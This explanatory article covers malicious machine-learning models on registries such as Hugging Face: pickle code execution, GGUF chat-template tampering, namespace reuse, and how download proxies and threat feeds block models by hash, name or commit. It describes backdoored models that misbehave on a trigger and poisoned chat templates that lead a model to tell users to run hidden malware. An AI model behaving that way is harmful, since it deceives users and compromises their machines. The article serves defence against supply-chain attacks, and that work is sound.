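# Blocking malicious machine-learning models by file hash and threat feed across registries and mirrors

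## Malicious models, registries and blocklists

A machine-learning model is a large set of numbers, produced by training on data, and a description of how to combine them with an input to get an output. Many developers never train a model from scratch and instead download one that someone else has published, usually from a registry (or hub), which is a public service for publishing and downloading models. The largest registry, Hugging Face, held 3,273,389 public model repositories on 26 November 2026, when Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all of them.

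Anyone with an account can upload to Hugging Face, and a few uploads contain programs that attack whoever loads them, for example by stealing passwords or giving a stranger control of the computer. Security companies scan the registry for these malicious models and keep lists of what they find. Software inside their customers' networks blocks downloads of anything on the lists. Antivirus products have worked in roughly this way for decades, but people tend to think of models as data rather than programs, which causes much of the trouble.

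### What a model repository contains

A model repository is a folder of files with a version history. The largest files hold the weights, the numbers learned in training. Small text files hold the configuration, such as the number of layers in the network, and the vocabulary that a language model uses to split text into pieces. A README file, called the "model card", describes the model to human readers. Hugging Face keeps the history with Git, the version-control system used for source code, and each saved state of the repository is called a revision.

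Some repositories also contain Python scripts. In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain that many newer neural networks have parts that the standard software libraries lack, so developers ship the code along with the weights. Without it, every user would have to rebuild the architecture by hand. Early networks consisted of standard layers, and a configuration file could describe them completely. Siddiq and colleagues analysed around 45,000 repositories with such custom code across five registries.

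The repository MustEr/gpt2-elite has no scripts and looks harmless. Its model card presents the model as an improved version of GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in 2019. Its Hugging Face page lists six files: a README, a Git settings file, a 666-byte configuration file, two vocabulary files of about a megabyte each, and a 71.5-megabyte weights file named `pytorch_model.bin`. Hugging Face's scanner marks the weights file as unsafe and the other five as safe. The weights file is a pickle, a format that can carry code. The scanner checks which Python functions a pickle refers to, so a pickle that refers to no suspicious functions can pass.

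### How loading a model can run code

Pickle is a Python format for saving objects to disk. PyTorch, the most popular library for building neural networks, has long used it for models. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, not a table of numbers. One of the instructions calls a function with given arguments. This instruction exists because some objects can be rebuilt only by repeating the function call that created them. A programmer can specify that call in a method named `__reduce__`.

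The pickle format does not limit which functions a file can call. An attacker can write a `__reduce__` method that names the function for running operating-system commands, and save the result in a model file. When a user opens the file with PyTorch's `torch.load`, Python runs the attacker's command with the user's permissions. It may then load working weights, so the user sees a normal model and no sign of the attack. Since version 2.6, released in early 2025, `torch.load` by default accepts only a short list of functions, but users can turn this check off and older versions remain in use.

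Loading the weights file of gpt2-elite runs Python code that has nothing to do with generating text. JFrog, which sells software for managing and scanning packages, cites the repository in *Detecting Malicious AI Models* as a malicious package that its scanner found. In October 2024, a second security company, Protect AI, marked the repository unsafe in its scan record *MustEr / gpt2-elite* (2024).

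The model is very probably a demonstration and not a criminal's work. Its card now opens with a warning not to download it and a note that it is for research only. JFrog has said that its research team uploaded another model, m3e_biased, from the same MustEr account. The author's motive makes little difference for scanning or blocklisting, since the file runs code when loaded.

Other formats carry less risk, or a different one. Zhao, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Models Are Codes*, sorted 15 common formats by whether an attacker can put code in them:

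| Formats | Typical use | Rating by Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| pickle, joblib, dill, cloudpickle, marshal | PyTorch, scikit-learn | Can run any Python code on opening |
| SavedModel, Checkpoint, TFLite, HDF5 | TensorFlow, Keras | Can run code through custom operators or "Lambda" layers, with some extra barriers |
| GGUF, ONNX | Running finished models, often on ordinary computers | No known way to inject code |
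| Safetensors, MsgPack, JSON, NPY/NPZ | Weights only | No known way to inject code |

Hugging Face developed safetensors to replace pickle. A safetensors file holds arrays of numbers and a short description of them, and opening it does not call any functions chosen by the file's author.

A model repository can contain a malicious script alongside a safe weights file. Hugging Face's `transformers` library will run Python files from a repository if the user sets `trust_remote_code`, and those files run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) describes a case that JFrog reported in November 2026. The attacker's `config.json` pointed to malicious Python files, so the code ran before the library had read any weights. One of the models in that campaign had no weights.

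The rating of GGUF is also out of date. A GGUF file includes a chat template, a small program that arranges the user's messages into the text that the model reads, and software that loads GGUF ignores any bytes after the end of the weights. Düzgün found attackers using both features together. They appended a Windows program to the end of the file, then changed the template so that the model began each answer with a command for the user to run. Opening the file runs nothing, as Zhao and colleagues said, but a user who trusts the model and pastes the command unpacks and starts the hidden program. Düzgün found five malicious GGUF models, with 2,428 downloads in total.

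### Hostile code and altered behaviour

All of these attacks target the computer or persuade its user to run something on it. An attacker can also tamper with what the model has learned. Trend Micro's *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI* describes backdoors introduced during training or fine-tuning. A backdoored model behaves normally until a particular trigger appears in its input, and then it might, for example, misclassify an image or leak data. A code-writing model might insert a security hole whenever a prompt mentions a certain company.

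A backdoor of this sort consists of slightly different numbers among the millions or billions in a model's weights. Scanners have no suspicious function call to find, and Trend Micro considers static code analysis ill-suited to the task. Once someone has identified a backdoored file, it is as easy to list as any other, but identifying it is hard. JFrog's scanners, for example, start by picking out models that execute code while loading, so a Safetensors file with a backdoor in its weights would never reach the next stage. Lists of malicious models therefore consist mostly of files with hostile code, and blocking everything on them does very little to protect an organisation against backdoors.

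"Malicious model" here does not include models that could help someone carry out an attack but do no harm to the computer that loads them, such as models whose safety training somebody has removed. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reported that in July 2026 the site hosted more than 6,500 models with labels indicating such removal.

### Mirrors, proxies, hashes and lists

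A file can reach a user directly from the registry, from a mirror, or through a download proxy. A mirror is a separately run copy of a registry's contents. Its operator synchronises it on their own schedule, copying files whether or not anyone has requested them. Ant Group, the Chinese financial technology company, ran a mirror of Hugging Face inside its own infrastructure, and Zhao and colleagues tested their detection system on it. A download proxy is a server inside an organisation that fetches a file when an employee asks for it and keeps a copy for later requests. It handles requests individually, so it can refuse one. JFrog's Artifactory can serve as a download proxy.

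The proxy needs to recognise a file to block the right request. Names are easy to change, so security products often use a file hash, a fixed-length value that a program computes from the file's bytes. The usual function is SHA-256, which produces 64 hexadecimal characters. Two copies of a file have the same hash whatever their source or name, but changing any byte produces a different hash. For example, the SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3.

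A hash is one type of indicator, an entry that a product uses to recognise a threat. Other indicators for a malicious model are the name of its repository, such as MustEr/gpt2-elite, and the internet address that its code contacts. A blocklist is a set of items to refuse; everything else is allowed. A company that blocks gpt2-elite by name still lets its staff download the other three million models. With an allowlist, only listed items are allowed, so a bank might approve forty models after review and refuse all others, including newly published ones.

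A threat feed is a machine-readable list of known threats that its publisher updates regularly and security products read automatically. JFrog's database of malicious models serves as a feed for JFrog's own products. The indicators that Düzgün listed at the end of a blog post are not a feed, but a feed publisher could add them to one.

### From upload to refusal

Suppose MustEr uploaded the weights file of gpt2-elite for the first time today. Hugging Face would store it as part of a new revision and record its SHA-256 hash. Hugging Face's scanners would examine the file and put a warning beside it, but JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* points out that users can still download and run a file marked unsafe at their own risk.

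JFrog's scanner, Xray, checks Hugging Face every few hours and finds that loading the file would execute code. A model can run code on loading for innocent reasons, so a second system then examines the code to determine whether it is malicious. Without this step, the model is only known to be flagged, meaning that a scanner has marked it as unsafe or suspicious. JFrog warns that some models with Hugging Face's "Dangerous" label are harmless and that some malicious models lack the label.

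After JFrog decides that the file is malicious, it adds the file to the database and sends the update to its customers. Later, a data scientist at one of those customers uses Python to request gpt2-elite. The company has configured its computers to send such requests to its proxy instead of directly to Hugging Face. The proxy finds the model in the database and returns an error instead of the file.

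The refusal protects only people who request the model through that proxy after the update arrives. Anyone who downloaded it earlier that day, or directly from Hugging Face, already has it. File hashes on the list also go out of date when the repository changes. According to the commit log on Hugging Face, gpt2-elite had seven revisions between August 2023 and September 2024, and the last one replaced the weights file. A blocklist with only the earlier file's hash would miss the current file, but one with the repository's name would block both.

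### The 2024 sweep and what followed

Public attention to the problem dates largely from early 2024, when JFrog announced that its scan of the models on Hugging Face had found around 100 with harmful payloads. According to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, 95 percent of them were PyTorch models and the rest used TensorFlow Keras. About a fifth opened a reverse shell, a connection from the victim's computer that lets a remote operator run commands on it.

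It is unclear how many of the 100 came from criminals. JFrog said that its count excluded false positives, but it also wrote that most "malicious" payloads on the site were attempts by researchers and bug-bounty hunters to show that they could run code. Even its main example, a model called baller423/goober2, is ambiguous. The model opened a reverse shell to an address on a South Korean research network, so JFrog thought researchers might have made it. JFrog set up a decoy machine with fake secrets and let it connect to the attacker's server, but no commands arrived and the connection dropped after a day.

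Later counts were somewhat higher or lower, depending on the method. Zhao and colleagues monitored more than 705,000 models for over three months in 2024 and found 91 malicious ones, or about one in 7,700. Trend Micro cites a later JFrog figure of 400 malicious models among more than a million. These are minimum counts, because a scanner detects only the techniques it can recognise, and Zhao and colleagues looked mainly at pickle-type files and Keras layers.

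Hugging Face began showing scan results from Protect AI in October 2024 and from JFrog the following year, next to those of its own scanners. Malicious files are still not always caught promptly. In March 2026, a repository posing as Alibaba's language model Qwen2 turned out to contain a reverse shell in a pickle file of about 10 kilobytes and no real weights. It had been up for three days and downloaded 108 times. Every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or not yet scanned it, according to *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026).

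Scanners also have many more models to check than they did. Hugging Face had about 750,000 models in July 2024. The number rose from 2.43 million to 2.96 million in the first seven months of 2026, a net gain of roughly 2,500 a day, according to Hugging Face's summer report, as cited in 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). The same report found that 85.6 percent of models had fewer than 200 downloads in total. A malicious model from a new account starts out among these, with few users to notice and report a problem, so whether it gets onto a list depends mostly on automated scanning.

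## What identifies a model file

When a client requests a file from Hugging Face, a proxy can check four values against a blocklist: the file hash, Git commit ID, repository name and download URL. The file hash identifies the contents of one file, and the commit ID identifies one saved state of the whole repository. The repository name and URL identify only a location, and its owner can change the contents.

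An imaginary repository, `example-org/reader`, has three files. `config.json` is 1 kilobyte. `modeling_reader.py` is a 20-kilobyte script that defines the network's layers. `pytorch_model.bin` is a pickle with 5 gigabytes of weights. The hostile code could be in the weights file, as in gpt2-elite, or in the script, as in the campaign that JFrog reported in November 2026.

### The hashes that Hugging Face publishes

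A program can request a file's metadata from Hugging Face without downloading the file. The metadata includes the file's size, the commit it belongs to and its ETag, a label that web servers use to show whether a file has changed. According to Hugging Face's *Downloading files*, the ETag is a SHA-1 hash for files that Git stores directly and a SHA-256 hash for files in Git LFS (Large File Storage), an extension that keeps big files outside the Git history. The script and the configuration file would therefore each have a 40-character Git SHA-1 hash, and the weights would have a 64-character SHA-256 hash.

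Git puts a short header with the file's length in front of the contents and hashes the two together, so the result differs from the file's ordinary SHA-1. For a file that contains "hello" and a line break, the Git hash begins ce013625 and the SHA-256 begins 5891b5b5. Nobody can work out either hash from the other without the file.

A real listing in Hugging Face's *Hub Python Library documentation* follows the same pattern. The repository lysandre/arxiv-nlp has seven files, and five of them, including a 554-byte `config.json`, have only a Git hash. The other two hold weights, one file for PyTorch and one for a library called Flax, and each has its own SHA-256. For `example-org/reader`, a program could learn the following before downloading anything:

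| File | Git hash (SHA-1) | SHA-256 | Xet hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| `config.json`, 1 KB | Of the file | None | None |
| `modeling_reader.py`, 20 KB | Of the file | None | None |
| `pytorch_model.bin`, 5 GB | Of a small stand-in file | Of the file | Of the file's chunks |

If a feed lists only SHA-256 values, a proxy can check the published hash of the weights against it and refuse the request before the transfer starts. For the script, the proxy has to download the file and compute the SHA-256 itself before deciding whether to pass it on. That takes almost no time for 20 kilobytes, but a product that relied only on published hashes would let every listed script through. A feed publisher can avoid this problem by also listing the Git hash, which anyone with a copy of the file can compute with `git hash-object`.

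Which hash a file gets depends on the repository's settings file, `.gitattributes`, which lists the name patterns that Git LFS should handle. A typical list on Hugging Face includes `*.bin`, `*.ckpt`, `*.h5` and `*.joblib`, so a 10-kilobyte pickle with one of these endings has a published SHA-256, just as a 5-gigabyte one does. At least one publisher on Hugging Face has added `*.json`, which gives configuration files a SHA-256 too. A malicious publisher could presumably remove `*.bin` from the list, so that a small `.bin` pickle would have only a Git hash.

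Hugging Face's download library also uses these hashes as file names. It saves files in a cache folder on the user's computer, and the weights of `example-org/reader` would be there under their SHA-256. An administrator could search laptops for listed weights by file name, without reading gigabytes of data. The search fails if the user chose a different download folder, because the library then keeps the original file names.

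### Git LFS pointers

With Git LFS, the Git history holds a short text file, called a pointer, in place of the weights. The pointer has three lines: the version of the pointer format, the SHA-256 of the real file, and the real file's size in bytes. Git LFS currently supports only SHA-256 for this hash. In lysandre/arxiv-nlp, a 134-byte pointer replaces 548 megabytes of PyTorch weights.

Git computes its own hash from the pointer, not the weights. A comment in the source code of Hugging Face's library, in a copy hosted by GeneNetwork, makes the same distinction. The listing for a weights file therefore contains two hashes, and the one labelled `blob_id` is the hash of the pointer, a tiny text file. If an analyst put that value in a feed by mistake, antivirus software hashing the weights would never find a match.

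### Chunks and bundles in Xet storage

Hugging Face bought XetHub in August 2024 to replace Git LFS, according to the company's *Xet History & Overview*. Git LFS detects only that a file has changed, and then stores and transfers the whole new version. Xet divides each file into chunks of about 64 kilobytes and stores each distinct chunk once, even if several files contain it.

Xet splits files by content-defined chunking, which places each cut according to the data around it. If it cut every 64 kilobytes, inserting a few bytes near the beginning of a file would shift the data relative to every later cut, and almost every chunk would look new. *XET*, a draft specification (Denis, 2026), describes the procedure. A program reads the file byte by byte and keeps a running 64-bit number. For each byte, it doubles the number, adds a constant from a fixed table and drops any overflow. It makes a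 cut when the top 16 bits are all zero, which happens by chance about once in 65,536 bytes. It makes no cut before a chunk reaches 8 kilobytes and always makes one if the chunk reaches 128 kilobytes.

A byte stops affecting the number after 64 doublings, so each cut depends only on the bytes just before it. After an insertion, the cuts soon return to the same points in the content. Hugging Face's *Deduplication* gives an example in which adding "very " before "lazy" in "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" changes one chunk out of four. With fixed six-character chunks, it would change three out of eight.

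Xet groups new chunks into bundles called xorbs, each with at most 64 megabytes or 8,192 chunks. The weights of `example-org/reader` would make about 78,000 chunks, which would need about 80 xorbs if none of the chunks were already in storage.

Chunks, bundles and files each have a Xet hash, computed with BLAKE3. A chunk's hash is computed from its bytes. For a file, the program hashes the hashes and lengths of all its chunks in small groups, then repeats the process on the results until one value remains. It hashes that value once more with a different key. The result is different from the SHA-256 of the whole file, though both are 64 hexadecimal characters long.

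Hugging Face's *Backward Compatibility with LFS* says the web interface shows the Xet hash for convenience, so people looking up files by hand could mistake it for a SHA-256 hash, which has the same format. A Xet hash pasted into a SHA-256 feed would pass a format check but never match anything. Xet also writes its hashes in an unusual byte order. In Denis's test data, the chunk hash of "Hello World!" has raw bytes beginning a29cfb08, but its written form begins d8d408e6. The SHA-256 of the same text begins 7f83b165.

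Existing SHA-256 lists still work with Xet because repositories keep the Git LFS pointer format, and Hugging Face's *xet documentation* requires anyone who uploads a file through Xet to commit a pointer with the SHA-256 of its contents. However, newer download programs assemble the file from parts of bundles, so a proxy may never handle the whole file.

Chunk and bundle hashes would make poor blocklist entries. By JFrog's estimate, a model family may share 95 percent of its weights across dozens of variants, so most chunks in a malicious copy of a popular model also belong to the clean original. A bundle could contain one harmful chunk and a thousand harmless ones. The hash of the harmful chunk alone would be specific enough, but an attacker can change it, like a file hash, by changing one byte.

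### What a commit ID covers

A commit ID is also a hash. According to jvns.ca's *Git's Core Data Model*, a commit records the names and contents of all the repository's files, the previous commit's ID, the author, the time and a message. The pointer to the weights is one of those files and contains their SHA-256, so one commit ID fixes the contents of all three files in `example-org/reader`. A file hash covers only one file, so a company that approved the weights by hash would not have approved the script.

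Commit IDs are of little use for blocking because they can change when the weights don't. Correcting a typo in the README, for example, creates a new commit ID. Hugging Face's documentation shows a cache containing two downloaded revisions of a small language model, julien-c/EsperBERTo-small, with different READMEs but the same 321-megabyte weights file. A block on the first commit would not apply to the second. Uploading the same files to another account also creates a new commit ID because the author and time are different.

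Commit IDs work better for allowing files than for blocking them. A developer who puts a commit ID in the `revision` setting of a download command will get either that exact state of the repository or an error. The setting also accepts a tag or a branch name, such as `main`, but these don't give the same guarantee because the owner can move them to a different commit.

### One model, many hashes

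A single model is often a collection of files. Publishers split large weights into pieces called shards. In an example from Hugging Face, one part of the image-editing model Qwen-Image-Edit consists of nine files. Publishers also save the same weights in several formats for different software. Many models have quantised versions, which store each weight with fewer bits so that the model fits on smaller computers.

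Suppose example-org publishes its weights as the original pickle, three safetensors shards and four quantised GGUF files. Blocking the whole model by hash would require listing all eight files' SHA-256 values, and a ninth when the publisher adds another version. But if only the pickle contains hostile code, listing just its hash is better, because employees can still use the safetensors files.

Small edits can also give one model many hashes. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* gives the example of a GGUF file of several gigabytes, where changing one line of metadata means uploading and storing a complete second file under Git LFS. The attackers Düzgün describes rewrote the chat template, which is part of this metadata. Each new wording gives the file a new SHA-256, even if every weight is the same. Similarity hashes, which measure how alike two files are, can still connect these versions.

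### One name, changing contents

A block on `example-org/reader` by name covers every file in the repository, every past revision and anything the owner adds later, but not copies under other names. It applies to repaired revisions as well as harmful ones, so an owner whose account an attacker briefly controlled stays blocked until someone removes the entry.

A request for a model by name usually returns the latest revision of `main`, which can change between downloads. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* shows that Artifactory's older folder layout handled these changes by keeping a series of time-stamped folders under one model name and branch, each with its own copy of the files. Two employees who requested the same name a week apart could have received different models.

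### Model namespace reuse

The owner behind a name can also change. Hugging Face model names have the form author/model. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that after an organisation deleted its account, anyone could register its author name. The new owner could then create a model with the old model's name, and every program that still requested that name would receive the new owner's files. Unit 42 calls this model namespace reuse.

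After a simple deletion, requests for the model fail with a 404 "not found" error until someone takes the name, so developers are likely to notice. The danger is harder to see if the owner first transferred the model to another account, because Hugging Face then redirects requests for the old name to the new one (status code 307) and old programs keep working. If the original account is later deleted and a stranger registers its name, the stranger's model takes priority over the redirect.

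Unit 42 illustrates this with an invented company, DentalAI, that publishes a model for finding cavities in dental images. A competitor buys DentalAI, moves the model to its own account and deletes the DentalAI account. Programs that request DentalAI's model still get the genuine model through the redirect. An attacker then registers the name DentalAI and uploads a malicious model, which the same programs download without any interruption that would warn anyone.

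Unit 42 tested the technique on two cloud services. Google's Vertex AI lets customers deploy models from Hugging Face and marks the ones that Google has verified as deployable. Several of these were listed under Hugging Face accounts that no longer existed. Unit 42 registered one of the account names, uploaded a model containing a reverse shell and deployed it through Vertex AI. The shell gave the team access to the container running the model, though the container had limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. On Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, the same method gave the team the permissions of the machine serving the model, and with them initial access to the customer's environment. The team removed both backdoors afterwards.

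Unit 42 also searched GitHub for programs that download models from Hugging Face, and checked whether the model authors' names were available to register. It found thousands of vulnerable projects, including some popular ones. Kaggle, a data-science site owned by Google, offered several models with the same weakness. Its users could have received a replaced model without contacting Hugging Face.

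Unit 42 reported the problem to Google in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have disappeared and blocks their deployment. Unit 42 also told Microsoft and Hugging Face, but wrote that the risk remained for anyone who fetches models by name alone. The takeovers it described were its own demonstrations, not criminal attacks.

Lists of names are unreliable under these conditions. A company with DentalAI's model on its allowlist would accept the attacker's replacement. A blocklist entry for a malicious account could block an honest user who registered the name later. A hash blocklist would not stop the replacement either until someone added the new file's hash.

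Unit 42 recommends requesting a specific commit. The attacker's files would have a different commit ID, so the download would fail. If the attacker had re-uploaded the original Git history, the request would succeed but return the original files. For important systems, Unit 42 advises keeping a scanned copy of the model in storage the organisation controls. It also advises searching code for model names, including comments and default settings, where developers tend to overlook them.

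### Download addresses

The address of a file on Hugging Face contains the repository name, the word "resolve", a branch or commit, and the file's path. For the weights in the example, the part after the site's name is `example-org/reader/resolve/main/pytorch_model.bin`. A blocklist entry with this address fails whenever a name would fail. It also fails when the same file is requested at a different address, either because a commit ID replaces `main` or because the download goes through a mirror or a company's own proxy, which employees reach by changing the `HF_ENDPOINT` setting.

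The data also comes from a different address than the one requested. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* explains that when an older download program requests a file in Xet storage, the Hub replies with a presigned address, a temporary link that includes permission to download. Such links typically expire within minutes or hours, according to Denis, so there is little point in adding them to a blocklist. Address rules are more useful for broad decisions, such as refusing everything from one account.

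The table below shows whether a block on the malicious weights of `example-org/reader` would still work after each of four events. A renamed copy is the same file in another account's repository. An edited file has at least one changed byte. The new revision changes only the README. A re-registered name now belongs to a different owner, who has uploaded different files.

| Block based on | Renamed copy | Edited file | New revision | Re-registered name |
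|---|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | Works | Fails | Works | Does not cover the new files |
| Git commit | Fails, unless the copy includes the original Git history | Fails | Fails | Does not cover the new files |
| Repository name | Fails | Works | Works | Blocks the new owner's files, harmful or not |
| Download address with `main` | Fails | Works if the path is the same | Works for `main`, fails for requests by commit | Blocks any new file at the same path |

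## How a proxy blocks a listed model

A proxy can refuse only the requests that reach it, so a company first has to change where its employees' software looks for models. Hugging Face's download library reads the server address from the `HF_ENDPOINT` setting and uses the public site if the setting is empty. With Artifactory, the address combines the company's server name with the name of a repository on that server. JFrog also tells users to set an access token, which identifies them to the proxy, and to raise two time limits to 86,400 seconds (a day), since large models can take a long time to download. Cloudsmith, which hosts private registries for companies, also uses `HF_ENDPOINT`. Programs that download models through the library need no other changes.

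### One request, step by step

Suppose a data scientist requests the latest version of `example-org/reader`, the imaginary repository with a configuration file, a script and 5 gigabytes of weights. The library first requests metadata for the branch `main`, so the proxy must find the commit that `main` currently points to. Cloudsmith's *Supported Formats* says that Cloudsmith converts branch names to commit IDs automatically. The proxy then has a repository name and a commit ID to look up, and none of the weights have left Hugging Face.

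Products differ in the details, but the general procedure is roughly this:

```
handle(user, repository, revision, file):
    commit = find_commit(repository, revision)   # what "main" means today
    item   = (repository, commit, file)

    if item is in the cache and not RECHECK_CACHE:
        decision = "serve"
    else:
        record = look_up(item)
        if the lookup service does not answer:
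            decision = "serve" if FAIL_OPEN else "refuse"
        else if there is no record yet:
            decision = "refuse" if BLOCK_PENDING else "serve"
        else if the record breaks a policy and no waiver applies:
            decision = "refuse" or "quarantine"
        else:
            decision = "serve"

    write_log(user, item, decision)
    return the file, or error 403
```

The company's administrator chooses the three settings in capitals. The record is the vendor's information about the model, and a policy is the company's rule for acting on it. In JFrog Curation, an add-on to Artifactory, each policy has one condition, such as "malicious package", and one action, according to JFrog's *Create Policies*. The action either blocks the download or does a "dry run", which logs the violation and lets the download continue. JFrog's *Part 1* recommends introducing blocks gradually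 because sudden blocks can disrupt developers' work.

The proxy normally answers a refused request with the web error 403, "forbidden". A guide for developers at the carmaker Ford shows the message that Curation sends with the error for a Java test package. The message contains the package's name and version, the policies it violated and a recommendation to use a different package. Quarantine looks the same to the user, but the proxy stores the file and withholds it until an administrator releases or deletes it.

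The log covers approved downloads as well as blocked ones. JFrog's *Features and Capabilities* says that every package Curation inspects gets an entry. If JFrog listed `example-org/reader` on Wednesday, an administrator could see who had downloaded it on Monday and check their computers.

A blocked model may still reach the user if the proxy has several sources for the same files. Artifactory can combine sources under one address and search them in order. JFrog gives conflicting accounts of what happens after a block. In one, the user gets a 403 error, and in the other, Artifactory continues searching the other sources. JFrog recommends having only one connection to each external registry and applying Curation to every connection, which avoids the problem in either case.

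### What each vendor checks

Curation looks up models in the JFrog Catalog, a database of packages and models that JFrog has already analysed. JFrog's *Stop Risky Components Entering Your Software Supply Chain* says this check causes no delay because Curation does not download and scan each file.

JFrog also has On-Demand Curation, for package sources that the catalogue does not cover. It is slower because the first request has to wait for a scan. JFrog's *On-Demand Curation* warns that a request for a large Docker image (a packaged software environment) can time out even after the scan has finished, because the catalogue still has to process the results. Most large files are ready within two or three minutes, but the result expires after an hour, so a build system that waits longer than that between attempts can keep timing out.

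The catalogue has information on 97.1 percent of Hugging Face models, according to JFrog. If the same share applied to the 3.27 million models that Düzgün scanned in November 2026, about 95,000 would have no record in it.

JFrog does not explain how Curation matches a request to a record. Its scanner, Xray, uses identifiers that start with `huggingface.ml://` for Hugging Face models, while JFrog's *XRAY* reserves SHA-256 references for generic files without a package manager, so Curation probably looks models up by name and version.

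One optional Curation check uses SHA-256. JFrog's *Block Downloads from Cached Remote Repositories* describes how Curation compares the hash of a cached package with the catalogue's hash for the same version, and can refuse the download if they differ. This catches a file that changed during download, but not a malicious file that arrived exactly as its author published it.

Sonatype, another company that sells package management software, has a similar product called Repository Firewall. It works with Sonatype's download proxy, Nexus Repository, and has supported Hugging Face models since Sonatype (2025) announced the feature in April 2025. In an entry in its public database, Sonatype (2026) lists two models called totally-harmless-model, one from the account ykilcher and one from NeuralTrustBank. Each has a repository name, the ending `pytorch_model` and a 40-character version. Sonatype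 (2025) used the same form in an earlier entry for a model called fake_model_run_calc.

Sonatype does not label the version, but it is too short for a SHA-256 hash and has the right length for a Git commit ID. If it is a commit ID and Firewall requires an exact match, the list would not cover any new revision of a listed model until Sonatype added that revision.

According to Cloudsmith's *Security policies for HuggingFace models*, Cloudsmith copies the results of Hugging Face's own scanners for each model it fetches, and a customer can write a policy to quarantine any model that a scanner has marked as unsafe. Such a policy would quarantine gpt2-elite, but it would have let through the fake Qwen2 model of March 2026, which no scanner on the site flagged in its first three days. Another Cloudsmith policy, which quarantines risky formats such as pickle, should have caught the fake model.

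Whether Cloudsmith blocks a model can also depend on the order of its policies. In its examples, a policy for trusted publishers comes first, and a model from an approved publisher skips all the others. A model from Microsoft's account would therefore reach users even if a scanner had marked it unsafe. This saves time, but it would help an attacker who had taken over the account.

Customers of different vendors can get different answers to the same request, since JFrog and Hugging Face do not always flag the same models.

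Cisco, the networking company, applies its list in three products, none of which is a download proxy. Its researchers scan Hugging Face and publish a threat feed for Cisco's own products. Cisco says that the reports in this feed include file hashes and "CDN routes", meaning the routes by which Hugging Face's delivery network supplies the files. The products are:

- **Secure Access** includes a web gateway, a service that inspects employees' web traffic. It blocks downloads from Hugging Face. The gateway has to decrypt the traffic first, and Cisco's *AI Supply Chain Report* lists decryption among the requirements.
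- **Secure Email** blocks messages with listed models as attachments.
- **Secure Endpoint** runs on employees' computers and stops programs from reading, writing or changing a listed file. Cisco says that this includes files that arrive in a ZIP archive from a shared drive.

The gateway's report shows allowed and blocked downloads by model name. It sorts models into three risk categories: code execution, restrictive licences and prohibited suppliers. Some models are therefore on Cisco's list for legal or political reasons and contain no hostile code.

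| System | Where it acts | Source of its verdict | How it matches a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| JFrog Curation | Download proxy | JFrog's catalogue | Probably name and version; SHA-256 only to check for changes |
| Sonatype Repository Firewall | Download proxy | Sonatype's database | Repository name, format and 40-character version |
| Cloudsmith policies | Private registry used as a proxy | Hugging Face's scan results and model details | By the model as fetched from Hugging Face |
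| Cisco web gateway | Web traffic | Cisco's threat feed | Not stated; reports use model names |
| Cisco email and endpoint products | Attachments and files on computers | Cisco's threat feed | Not stated; the feed includes file hashes |

None of these vendors documents blocking a model because its SHA-256 hash is on a list of malicious files. Cisco's email and endpoint products probably block by hash, since the feed supplies hashes and a file in an attachment or on a laptop may no longer have its repository name. A proxy that matches only by name and version would miss renamed copies of a listed file.

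### Files already in the cache

A harmful file can enter the proxy's cache before any vendor lists it. If an employee downloads `example-org/reader` on Monday and JFrog lists it on Wednesday, a colleague who requests it on Thursday still receives the cached copy, because by default Curation checks files only when they come from outside.

JFrog Curation checks cached files only when two settings are on. One makes the option available across the platform, and the other turns it on for a particular policy. An administrator who finds only the first may wrongly believe that Curation is checking the cache. The audit log can help, because it records whether each file came from outside or from the cache.

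Sonatype's Firewall has no equivalent switch, judging by an exchange on the company's community forum. In the thread *Will Nexus Firewall only scan a component as it enters a proxy*, the user dotjem.com asked what would happen to a package that was found to be malicious after download. The reply confirmed that Firewall evaluates a component only on entry. It recommended Lifecycle, a separate Sonatype product that monitors the applications a company builds, for catching problems discovered later. Lifecycle could find a listed model in one of those applications, but it might miss a model that a data scientist was only trying out.

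Sonatype says Firewall rechecks quarantined components every night for two weeks after quarantine and releases any that no longer break a policy. This corrects mistaken blocks, but it doesn't find malicious files that Firewall has already let in.

Even a proxy that rechecks its cache does not remove the copy on the first employee's laptop. An endpoint product could block that copy the next time a program tried to open it.

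### When the lookup gives no answer

A lookup can fail because the service is unreachable or because the vendor has not analysed the model yet. During an outage, Sonatype refuses new files by default. According to its *What happens when I request components from a proxy repository*, a new component goes into a "pending" state and the user gets a 403 error. When the service returns, it evaluates the component and releases it if it passes.

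Administrators can choose the opposite behaviour, called fail-open mode. Sonatype says that developers can then download new components during an outage, except those already in quarantine. An administrator has to set the mode through a programming interface, and any later change through the web interface, such as updating a password, resets it.

Refusing new models during an outage seems the better choice for most companies. Staff can usually keep working with models they already have, while a malicious model could give an attacker control of a computer within seconds of being loaded.

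A missing record is more common than an outage, since it can happen with any newly published model. JFrog lets each policy either block such a model or ignore it until the catalogue has a record. If one policy ignores it, the others still apply. JFrog expects analysis to take usually two or three hours, and up to four. Blocking the model in the meantime protects a company only if the analysis then finds the hostile code, which is one reason some companies also use hold periods. JFrog's earlier platform-wide setting blocked unanalysed packages by default, and JFrog's *General* marks the option to allow them as "not recommended".

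When a JFrog policy applies to a single project, Curation has to look up which repositories belong to that project. If the lookup fails, the policy does not apply and the download may go ahead. If the lookup fails under an organisation-wide policy, Curation ignores any exceptions for particular projects and enforces the policy. A company that wants to block malicious models everywhere should therefore use an organisation-wide policy.

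### Waivers and exemptions

Sometimes a team needs a blocked model, perhaps to study it or because the listing looks wrong. In Curation, a developer can request a waiver, which the system approves at once or sends to a reviewer, depending on the company's rules. The log records the request and the decision.

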